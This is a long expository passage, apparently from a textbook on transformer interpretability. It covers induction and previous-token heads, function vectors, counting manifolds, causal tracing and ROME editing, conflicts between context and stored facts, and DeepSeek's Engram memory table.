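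They averaged each word's representations over the most recent 50 tokens, then plotted the averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 26 of 32, the plot had no clear structure after a short text but came to resemble the grid after a long one. The same thing happened when the words were arranged in a ring and the text consisted of random pairs of neighbours. "Apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

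A two-dimensional plot can be deceptive, so Park and colleagues also calculated the Dirichlet energy of the averages:

E = the sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of neighbouring words i and j

Here hᵢ is the average representation of word i. For example, suppose three words are in a row, apple–car–bird, and each representation is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 1² + 1² = 2. If they are 0, 2 and 1, it is 2² + 1² = 5, because "apple" is now farther from its neighbour "car". A low energy means that neighbours have similar representations. The energy would also be low (zero) if all the words had the same representation, but the plots rule this out. Standardising the representations gave similar, though noisier, results.

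Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to correct neighbours. Accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, and the energy reached its minimum shortly before the faster rise. Larger grids needed more context before accuracy rose quickly. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations and that this allows it to do the task. They proposed that the model reorganises them by a process equivalent to minimising the energy, and proved that vectors with minimal energy would produce plots like the ones they saw. The proof does not establish that the model uses such a process.

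A structure learned in training can persist in a model's representations alongside a new one learned from context. For example, language models learn in training to represent the days of the week in a circle. When Park and colleagues placed the seven days on a ring in a scrambled order, the two strongest directions of variation in the representations still showed the usual order, while the third and fourth showed the new ring. The model still followed the new order well when it had enough context.

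### Would copying produce the same grid?

Each step of the walk leads to a neighbour, so a model could also do the task by repeating what followed the current word earlier. Park and colleagues considered this and compared the model with a simple memorisation rule. With n words, the chance that a given word has appeared after l tokens is about

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For 16 words and 100 tokens, this is over 0.99. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reports a replication in which Llama-3.1-8B needed about 1,000 tokens to reach an accuracy of 0.90. The comparison rules out a model that copies perfectly after seeing a word once or twice, but not an induction circuit, which can copy imperfectly and improve as the same pair of words recurs.

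Arditi tested that possibility by removing heads selected from a ranking on repeated random tokens. The texts were 1,400-token walks on the four-by-four grid.

| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still present |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |

Removing random heads reduced accuracy only to about 0.85, while removing just the top four induction heads reduced it to about 0.60, so the task relies heavily on the induction circuit. The middle row matters most for the dispute. There, the grid remained while accuracy fell sharply, so a grid-like arrangement of the words is evidently not enough for the model to predict neighbours.

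Arditi attributes the grid itself to previous-token heads. The word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours on the grid, and a previous-token head adds information about that word to the representation of "apple". Averaging this representation over many occurrences then gives "apple" plus a mixture of all its neighbours.

Suppose ten words form a ring, and each has a random vector of length 1 in a space with many dimensions, so that any two vectors are nearly at right angles. Adding half of each of its two neighbours' vectors to each word's vector raises the cosine similarity between adjacent words to 1/1.5 = 0.67, because each now contains part of the other. Words two steps apart share one neighbour and have a similarity of 0.25/1.5 = 0.17. All other pairs stay near zero. This mixing turns random vectors into a ring without any search for a global structure. Arditi did the same for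 the grid, with random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and the grid appeared after one round of mixing.

Individual representations also fit this account. When "math" followed "plane", its representation tended to lie between the average representations of the two words.

Mixing can produce a grid, but something else must determine when it appears. Arditi acknowledges this serious gap in the mixing account. Previous-token heads are active from the start of a text, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Averaging over more occurrences does not explain the delay in Park and colleagues' results, since their average never covered more than 50 tokens. The simple model also adds the neighbour's whole vector, whereas a real head passes it through a low-rank OV circuit, and later layers transform the result further.

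### The case for both mechanisms

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B combines induction with a representation of the whole structure. They gave the model sequences that alternated every 100 tokens between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. When both structures used the same 16 words and contributed equally, they found the grid and the ring represented in orthogonal subspaces. They say that simple copying would blend the two.

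That prediction is open to question. With neighbour mixing, each word's average would contain both its grid neighbours and its ring neighbours, and different directions of variation might then show different structures. Their numerical measure, a normalised version of the Dirichlet energy, gives no sign that the ring had become clearer. A lower value would mean a better match, but they report that the value for the ring went from 0.785 after a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

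Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that the model needed more context to adapt to the grid than to the ring. They attribute this to a preference for simpler structures. But the grid has 24 links and the ring has only 16, so each pair of neighbours recurs less often on the grid, which could also slow down copying.

Their interventions provide stronger evidence that the representations affect the output. They ran the model on a grid text and a ring text that ended with the same word, then replaced the final token's representation in the ring run with the one from the grid run. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours. It also raised the probability of grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the ring text. However, those pairs could have occurred in the grid text, and by a late layer the representation taken from that run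 may already have contained a prediction made by induction heads.

A second intervention partly avoids this problem. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average representation in ring texts from the average in grid texts, then added five times the difference to the representations in new ring texts. This produced about 45% of the full shift toward grid neighbours, while random vectors had almost no effect. Raising the probability of particular pairs missing from the ring text was much harder. The model therefore seems to have a general signal for the type of text that influences its predictions, but the evidence that it uses a map of the grid is weak.

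### Can the model use the structure for another task?

Copying and a true map would lead to different behavior when the model has to do something other than continue the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They used grids and lines of 16 or 25 words with Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and with OLMo-2-13B.

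In one experiment, models had to predict the next word in a walk over words arranged in a grid or line. The walk was either in the model's own unfinished reply, which it continued directly, or in a user's message, which it answered with the next word. The only important difference was a few formatting tokens between the walk and the answer. The words' representations matched the grid or line equally well in both cases, but the models reliably predicted a valid next word only when they continued the walk directly.

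An induction circuit would explain this failure. It finds earlier occurrences of the current token and uses what followed them to predict the next one. The current token is the last word of the walk when the walk continues directly, but after the formatting tokens it is a marker, and what followed earlier markers carries no information about the grid. Lepori and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so this remains an interpretation.

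In their other experiment, the model saw the walk, followed by up to ten examples of a rule linking each word to the word one or two steps below it on the grid, and then had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy on the four-by-four grid was around 40% for both distances. For one step, choosing a neighbour at random would give about 33%. For two steps, the required pairs never occur next to each other in the walk, so 40% suggests that some models made limited use of the grid's structure.

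Some models scored above 75% when Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. Representations of the same words also reflected the grid less well in the later examples, where the model needed that structure, than during the walk.

Models that write out their reasoning did better, but only on lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini failed on the grids, even after walks of 1,500 tokens. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when they were told the coordinates. These models date from 2025, and later ones may be better at recovering a grid from a walk. For the open models, the results support the view that much of the geometry is a by-product of predicting the next word and that a small part is available for other uses.

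### Compressing a task into one vector

Examples in a prompt can produce a representation of the task that the model then uses. To continue "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" with "small", the model has to work out that the task is to give the opposite. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they called a function vector, to the position where the model gives its answer.

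These are the function-vector heads that Yin and Steinhardt compared with induction heads. Researchers identify them with the test on shuffled answers, then add up the heads' average outputs for one task to get the function vector, as Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues explain in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). Researchers then add this vector to the residual stream while the model reads a prompt without examples, such as "fast:". If the transfer works, the model answers "slow".

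The averaging removes what is particular to one prompt. Suppose a head's output at the last colon is (2, 1) after "big" and (2, −1) after "early". The average is (2, 0), which keeps only what the two prompts share. If a second head has an average of (0, 1), the function vector is their sum, (2, 1). This is the same idea as estimating the difference between binding vectors by averaging over many words.

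The vector doesn't contain the answer to the new question, because "fast" did not occur in the prompts that produced it. The model must retrieve "slow" through an association stored in its weights, and the examples determine which of the stored associations of "fast" it uses.

Todd and colleagues report that inserting the vectors in the middle layers had strong effects across a range of tasks and models. The vectors also worked in ordinary text that did not resemble the original prompts. They often contained information about the possible answers, such as that the answer should be a capital city, but this information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector. To some extent, adding two vectors produced one for a combined task.

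Hendel, Geva and Globerson found something similar in the same year and called it a task vector. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that the two differ in how they are extracted. A task vector is taken directly from the residual stream, so researchers don't have to choose individual heads. But it also includes what earlier layers and MLP layers have added to the stream, so it is less specific to attention's contribution.

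The model takes several steps to assemble this information. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced the flow of information through Gemma-2 2B on five tasks. They found that the model first adds context to the representations of individual examples and then combines them.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors and task vectors from different tokens in prompts with eight examples. The vectors that could transfer the task came mainly from the colons just before the answers. The model may still hold information about the task between the colons, but apparently in a form that a single vector doesn't capture.

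The method also failed on some models. Li and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, from 16 in a model with 4 billion parameters to 80 in one with 27 billion. They obtained transferable function vectors from Qwen3 models, but could not get the vectors to work without examples in any of the Gemma 3 models they tried. The Gemma 3 models may still represent the tasks, but across more heads or layers than the method covers. Even so, success in one family of models is a poor basis for claims about language models in general.

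### Counting characters along a curve

Some representations change predictably with every token. In text with lines of fixed width, for example, a model has to predict the next line break from the tokens alone. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and represents the total as a point on a curve in a low-dimensional space. The point moves along the curve as the line gets longer. Different features respond to different parts of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular places.

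The model also has to measure how wide the lines are. The head with three behaviours that Luger and colleagues examined does this with the help of character-counting heads in the previous layer.

A curve is useful because attention compares vectors by their dot product, which on a circle is highest when two points coincide. If the model instead stored the current count and the line width as lengths along one straight direction, their dot product would keep growing with the count rather than peaking where the two numbers match.

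Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads "twist" the curve. Without the twist, a head comparing the current count with the line width would score highest only when the line was already full. As a simplified example, suppose lines are 50 characters wide and 100 characters make a full turn, so each character corresponds to 3.6 degrees. If a QK circuit rotates the count forward by eight characters, the dot product is 1 when the count is 42, with eight characters left. It falls to 0.88 when either 16 characters or none are left.

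One such head can't distinguish between those last two cases, because they give the same score. A second head can if its rotation shifts the count by 16 characters instead, because it then gives 1 when 16 characters are left and 0.54 when none are. Together, the two scores indicate how much space remains. The model also has to account for the length of the next word, since a ten-character word fits if 16 characters are left but not if eight are.

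The parameters fix the rotation and the text determines both points on the curve, so the head can apply the same comparison to lines of different widths. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an informal follow-up, repeated the line-breaking test on open models and found that size alone did not determine how well they did.

### Heads that relay concepts between positions

A model can hold the same count in more than one form. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a later paper led by Gurnee, looks for representations that a model can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, it calculates a direction that, on average across many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The paper calls combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

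When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, number words were almost absent from the J-space. Replacing directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model had to state a line's length, number words appeared in the J-space, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model therefore places line breaks using a representation largely separate from the one it uses to report line length.

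The paper also tests which heads carry J-space content from one position to another by multiplying each direction by a head's OV circuit. The output should be large and should resemble the original direction more than the directions for other words. For example, the output for "France" should be closer to the "France" direction than to the "Spain" direction. The paper calls the best 1% of heads in the middle layers by these criteria "broadcast heads". It also applies the criteria to other sets of directions, including a randomly rotated copy of the J-space, and finds no heads that relay any of these sets as well as the broadcast heads relay the J-space.

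They then removed the broadcast heads. At the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 strongest words in the J-space at each position stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so ordinary prediction depended on this relay much less than the J-space did.

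Removing the broadcast heads did far more harm to performance on a task that requires moving information between positions. The researchers inserted the direction for a concept, such as "lightning", into the representations of a user's message and asked the model what it had detected. The concept was present only at earlier positions, so attention had to carry it to the reply. The model named the concept in 54% of trials normally and in 9% without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads instead did not reduce the rate.

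Random heads are a fairly weak control, since many of them may copy little of anything. A comparison with heads that copy other content equally well would show more clearly whether the broadcast heads have a special role. The selection also ignores the QK circuit, so it identifies heads that can pass a concept on intact but doesn't explain what makes them attend to the concept's position.

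## When the text and a stored fact disagree, which one decides the answer?

Either the text or the stored fact can decide the answer, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. If a prompt claims that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital, some language models answer "London" and others "Warsaw". Attention heads that copy from the text raise the logit of "London", associations stored in the weights raise the logit of "Warsaw", and both contributions are added to the same residual stream. The stored associations are easiest to study in prompts without a contradiction, where the model only has to recall a fact.

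### Tracing a fact through the layers

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) investigates where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Its method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its representations.
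2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved representation, at one position and one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single representation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer.

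They then repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring a representation in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, but restoring one in a higher layer still worked. When they held the attention outputs instead, they found no such difference between low and high layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recognise the subject and add its properties to the representation, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

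### Rewriting a fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues changed individual facts by editing one MLP layer, a method they call ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat the layer's second matrix, W, as a memory of key-value pairs. The key k is the layer's internal activation at the subject's last token, averaged over several random beginnings of the text. To find the value v, they search for an output that makes the model predict the new object, such as "Paris", while leaving its continuation of "The Space Needle is a" almost unchanged. The new matrix is

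new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how strongly the layer's usual keys point in each direction. Including C in the formula shifts the change away from directions that other keys use heavily. If C were the identity matrix and k had length 1, the formula would be the delta rule with β = 1.

The earlier example of interference shows the benefit. There, the delta rule stored a second pair with the key (0.6, 0.8), and the first key then returned (3.12, 3.04) instead of the correct (3, 1). If C = [9, 0; 0, 1], meaning the layer's keys lie mostly along the first direction, the first key returns (3.02, 1.33) after the same pair is stored. The second key still returns exactly its new value.

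Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts to which GPT-2 XL had originally assigned a low probability. The first two columns show the percentage of cases in which the edited model assigned a higher probability to the new, false object than to the true one. The last column shows the percentage in which the true object was still more probable for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

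| Model | Original prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| After ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| After ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The effects went beyond the edited sentence. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. But linking the Space Needle to a new city doesn't also link that city to the Space Needle, which takes a second edit. ROME therefore changes what the model says about a particular subject but leaves out much of what would also need to change if the new fact were true.

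### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as confirmation of causal tracing, since edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether causal tracing also predicted where edits would work for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a given layer with the success of an edit at that layer.

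Tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, although editing methods work well in layers 4 to 9.

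A ceiling effect may partly explain this. ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible improvement at layer 6 and over 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion for other editing methods, success measures, models and datasets, so the ceiling is unlikely to explain all of it. They also designed an editing task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edit has to recover the correct answer from a noisy subject. Tracing results predicted success somewhat on this task, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

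The residual stream may explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that didn't originally supply the fact. An edit can leave the old association in place and add enough support for "Paris" to outweigh "Seattle" before later heads read the subject's representation. Many layers can do this, so a successful edit shows that a layer can supply a fact but is only weak evidence that it did so before the edit. The tracing experiments don't depend on this inference, so they remain evidence about which representations carry the fact while the model reads a prompt.

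### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how information moves from a prompt's subject to the answer. For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by" and the answer is "Apple". They describe recall in three steps.

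1. Early MLP layers enrich the representation of the subject's last token with many of its attributes.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last position.
3. Attention heads in later layers use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject.

To measure the enrichment, they applied the unembedding matrix to the representation at the subject's last token and looked at the 50 highest-ranked tokens. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They also measured what share of the 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J when they used the average of the subject's token embeddings instead.

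This strategy is sensible because the causal mask prevents the computation at "Music" from using the later words "is owned by", which specify the attribute needed.

For the other two steps, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to selected words across a group of neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the correct answer by 35 to 45%, and blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%. The effect of blocking the non-subject words peaked in earlier layers, so the last position normally receives the relation before it receives the information about the subject. This order also held when the prompt named the relation before the subject.

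### Facts stored in attention heads

In the third step, attention heads can store facts themselves as well as move facts stored in MLP layers. If a head only copied, the attribute would already have to be present in the subject's representation. Geva and colleagues found that the heads that extract attributes often contain the link between subject and attribute in their own parameters. The OV circuit of such a head turns a representation of "Beats Music" into support for "Apple". This is the same kind of stored association as the skip-trigrams in one-layer models, except that it starts from an enriched representation instead of a token embedding. Geva and colleagues observed extraction by attention in about 70% of the predictions.

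Attention heads can recall facts without any MLP layers. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) constructed a much simpler, one-layer model that does this with two heads. The relation head attends to the word for the relation and promotes every answer of that type. The subject head attends to the subject and suppresses every answer that does not belong to it. The table shows how this works for the question of which country the Colosseum is in, using an example with two landmarks, the Colosseum and the Parthenon, and two attributes for each.

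| Possible answer | Relation head (country) | Subject head (Colosseum) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Greece | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Roman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doric | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Neither head identifies the answer alone, but "Italy" has the highest sum. The OV circuits contain all the facts, and the text determines which subject and relation the heads attend to. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained a three-head model on artificial data, two of the heads developed attention patterns and outputs that closely matched the construction. The model had no MLP layers, so this doesn't show how larger models divide facts between attention and MLP layers.

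That division may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than MLP layers do. It also argues that the earlier tracing method did not suppress attention's influence enough, and it uses a stricter test that blocks each layer's output directly. The MLP-centred account fits the GPT models on which Meng and colleagues developed it, but it may not hold for every transformer.

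### Using the text to choose a stored fact

Text and memory can also work together, as in few-shot tasks. In the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", the examples show that the stored fact to recall is the Parthenon's country, "Greece". Vasudeva and colleagues call this contextual recall.

One study trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer on invented facts about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes. In the training texts, the words between a subject and an attribute followed patterns that revealed the type of attribute. The model learned the facts and could complete such texts, but its accuracy was close to zero when the prompt contained only subject-attribute pairs without the words in between.

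Further training on such pairs for half the subjects also solved the problem for the other half. Those other subjects did not appear in the new format during training, so the model must have learned a new way to reach facts from its first round of training. Further training on texts with one to five words between subject and attribute also worked, even though the test prompts had no words there.

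After this training, prompts that called for the same type of attribute produced similar representations in the second attention layer, and the similarity grew with the first few examples. Replacing one of these representations with the average for a different type shifted the predictions toward that type. The averages therefore act like function vectors, which also select among a word's stored associations. It is uncertain how far the result applies to language models, whose training data contain many lists and pairs that could teach the same skill. Still, the result shows that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact is missing from the weights, because the prompt may fail to trigger it.

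### A false capital in the prompt

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for that country's capital in a question-and-answer format. A model could give either the false capital from the prompt or the one it had memorised. They tested versions of GPT-2 and Pythia with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that a model was more likely to give the memorised answer if the country, or the false capital, was common in the training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated and extended the experiment with 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. It covered 47,299 combinations of a country and a false capital, as well as five other kinds of fact.

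On average, the models gave the memorised answer for 30% of the capitals, 58% of the official languages and 7% of the company founders. The low figures are partly due to facts the models had not memorised. Even without a contradiction, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models never completed a prompt about a book with the correct author. When a model has no stored answer, following the text doesn't show that the text overrode one. For capitals and languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters had normally memorised at least 85% of the answers, so the text usually did conflict with a stored fact.

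Larger models relied more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and memorised answers for capitals. A country's frequency had a less consistent effect, which appeared in 17 of the 31 models but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, but they estimated frequency from a general collection of text because the training data of several models are private. Additional training after pretraining reduced memorised answers for capitals by an average of 10 percentage points in Qwen3 and increased them by 41 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

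Changes to the prompt had even larger effects.

| Change to the prompt | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Of course, the capital of Poland is" replaces the question | Qwen3-14B | Memorised answers rise from 0% to 95% |
| The false statement occurs twice | All Pythia models | 85–97% of answers follow the text |
| "is London" becomes "is not London" | Pythia-12B | Answers that follow the text fall by 42 points |
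| About 120 tokens of fluent text elaborate the false claim | All 31 models | Answers that follow the text rise by a median of 19 points |
| 128 tokens about plant cells separate the statement from the question | Pythia-2.8B | Answers that follow the text rise from 29% to 93% |
| The same text about plant cells | Ministral-3 3B Base | Answers that follow the text fall by 39 points |

A modest change in logits can reverse an answer. Suppose the weights add 5 to the logit of "Warsaw" and the copying heads add 4 to the logit of "London". If no other word competes, "Warsaw" gets 73% of the probability. If a second copy of the false statement raises the contribution for "London" from 4 to 6, "London" gets 73% instead. In all the model families, the preference for one answer became clearly visible only in the second half of the layers.

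Induction explains some of the results but not others. Repeating the false statement gives an induction head a second place to copy from, and the word "not" hardly affected the smallest Pythia model's answers, as one would expect if it mostly copied. But an induction circuit should work best when the prompt ends with the opening words of the false statement, "The capital of Poland is". With this ending, Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer 71% of the time, compared with 0% when the prompt ended with the question. Surprisingly, putting the false statement directly before the question also made it less influential. When Fouilhé and colleagues did this by moving the text about plant cells ahead of the statement, the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers that followed the statement fell from 92.5% to 40.7%.

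These figures come from raw text completion. Fouilhé and colleagues used no chat format and limited answers to ten tokens, so models trained to reason at length could not do so. An assistant with enough tokens to point out the contradiction may behave differently.

### Other influences on the outcome

In most of these prompts, the model meets the false claim before it has produced an answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes them from cases in which the stored answer is already part of the exchange, for example because the model stated it earlier in a conversation. In those cases, each one-unit increase in a fact's popularity, on a logarithmic scale, reduced the odds of following the text by 31 to 40%. A model that followed the text half the time would do so about 38 to 41% of the time for a fact one unit more popular. The paper also cites a 2024 study by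 Marjanović and colleagues, which found that how much a fact changes over time predicted the model's behavior better than its popularity did. Following the text more often for changeable facts would be useful, since a new text is more likely to be right about a current office-holder than about a date of birth.

The effect of a disagreement also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) kept the facts the same and varied what the model had to do with them. Contradictions had little effect on tasks that required little stored knowledge, but substantially reduced performance on those that required a lot. The paper also found that repeating the text, which makes a model rely on it more, can hurt performance when the stored answer is correct.

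### Is there a switch between text and memory?

If some heads always favoured the text and others always favoured memory, researchers could control a model by strengthening one group. Yu and colleagues reported heads that promoted either the text's answer or the stored one. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jin and colleagues (2024) also identified "memory heads" and "context heads", but these names describe what a head mainly does, and it may have other functions.

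A 2025 study by Li and colleagues makes a simple switch unlikely. As Fouilhé and colleagues summarise it, heads could exchange roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, and the combined effect of several interventions was not always the sum of their separate effects. Changing one head may therefore have the intended effect on one kind of prompt but not on another. This fits the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku that one head can do different things on different texts. The sum of logits in the example above is also a simplification, because strengthening one head can change what later heads do.

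*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that earlier studies located stored facts in particular layers but found no such location for the use of context, which they attributed to induction.

### A separate table for familiar phrases

A transformer normally stores its facts in the same attention and MLP layers that process the text. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and DeepSeek introduced Engram, a design that gives a model a separate table for short, familiar sequences.

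At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens in the table, after merging variants such as "Apple" and "apple". Even after merging, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, too many for each to have its own row. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sequence into a row number, therefore assigns many sequences to the same row. Engram uses eight such functions for each length and joins the vectors from the selected rows, so two sequences are unlikely to share all their rows. The vectors are learned in training.

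The retrieved vector e is the same whenever these tokens occur, so the model needs a way to ignore it. Engram computes a key k and a value v from e, compares the key with the current representation h, and adds αv to the residual stream, where

α = σ(h·k / √d)

Here h and k have been rescaled to a standard length, d is the number of values in the representation, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A score of 3 gives α = 0.95, and a score of −3 gives 0.05. A softmax over a single entry would always give it a weight of 1, whereas the sigmoid can bring the weight close to 0 and so exclude the entry almost entirely.

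Cheng and colleagues compared a model with this table to one without it. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Both were mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks (experts) and each token uses only a few. To make room for the table's 5.7 billion parameters, the researchers reduced the selectable experts in each layer from 72 to 55.

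| Test | Main demand | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | Facts | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| DROP | Reading a passage | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The table helped on every test, but least on the two that mainly measure recall of isolated facts, so its benefit can't come only from storing more facts. In smaller experiments, the best models had 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token in the table. Models with a much larger share there did worse because they had too few experts left.

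### What the table took over

The gate opens most clearly at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". An ordinary transformer takes several layers to assemble such a name. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of "Diana, Princess of Wales", in which the representation at "Wales" described a country in layers 1 to 3, a royal title in layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only in layer 6. With the table, the model could do some of this in one step. Its representations in layer 5 most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without a table, and its early layers were closer to the final prediction than that model's were.

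Cheng and colleagues then switched the table off in the trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their previous level, with TriviaQA falling furthest, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93% of theirs. This is strong evidence that the model depended on the table for facts and much less for understanding a passage. But the drop overstates how much knowledge the table added, because the model had the table throughout training and didn't need to store the same facts elsewhere. The model trained without a table answered nearly as many TriviaQA questions as the one with it, so most of the facts had apparently moved into the table from other parts of the model.

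The clearest gains were on long texts. To make the comparison fair, Cheng and colleagues chose an earlier version of the Engram model that had the same pretraining loss as the fully trained model without a table. They then gave both models the same additional training on texts of 32,768 tokens. The model with the table had an accuracy of 97.0% on a test with several questions about hidden statements, compared with 84.2% for the model without it, and 87.2% compared with 77.0% on a test that required following the values of variables. It scored slightly lower at finding a single hidden statement, with 97.6% compared with 100%.

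Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the table handling local phrases, which leaves attention free for distant information. This is plausible, since many heads attend mostly to nearby tokens. But their evidence consists of test scores and comparisons between layers, which don't show where the heads attended. A direct test would compare the two models' attention patterns to see whether fewer heads in the Engram model attend to neighbouring tokens.

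DeepSeek has since used the design in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. The model also introduced several other changes, so we can't tell from its results how much the tables contribute.

Engram makes the conflict between text and memory unusually easy to locate. At the end of "The capital of Poland is", the table lookup uses at most "of Poland is", so it retrieves the same vector whether or not the text has named London as the capital. Only the gate can take the earlier claim into account. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gate suppresses the retrieved contribution when memory and context disagree, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, like the original 27-billion-parameter model. In block 2, the representation has passed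 through only one attention layer, too few for an induction circuit to connect the second "Poland" with "London". By block 15, it has passed through enough layers to make that connection, but the earlier gate may already have allowed the stored association to be added to the residual stream.

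## How much of a trained model's attention depends on the input?

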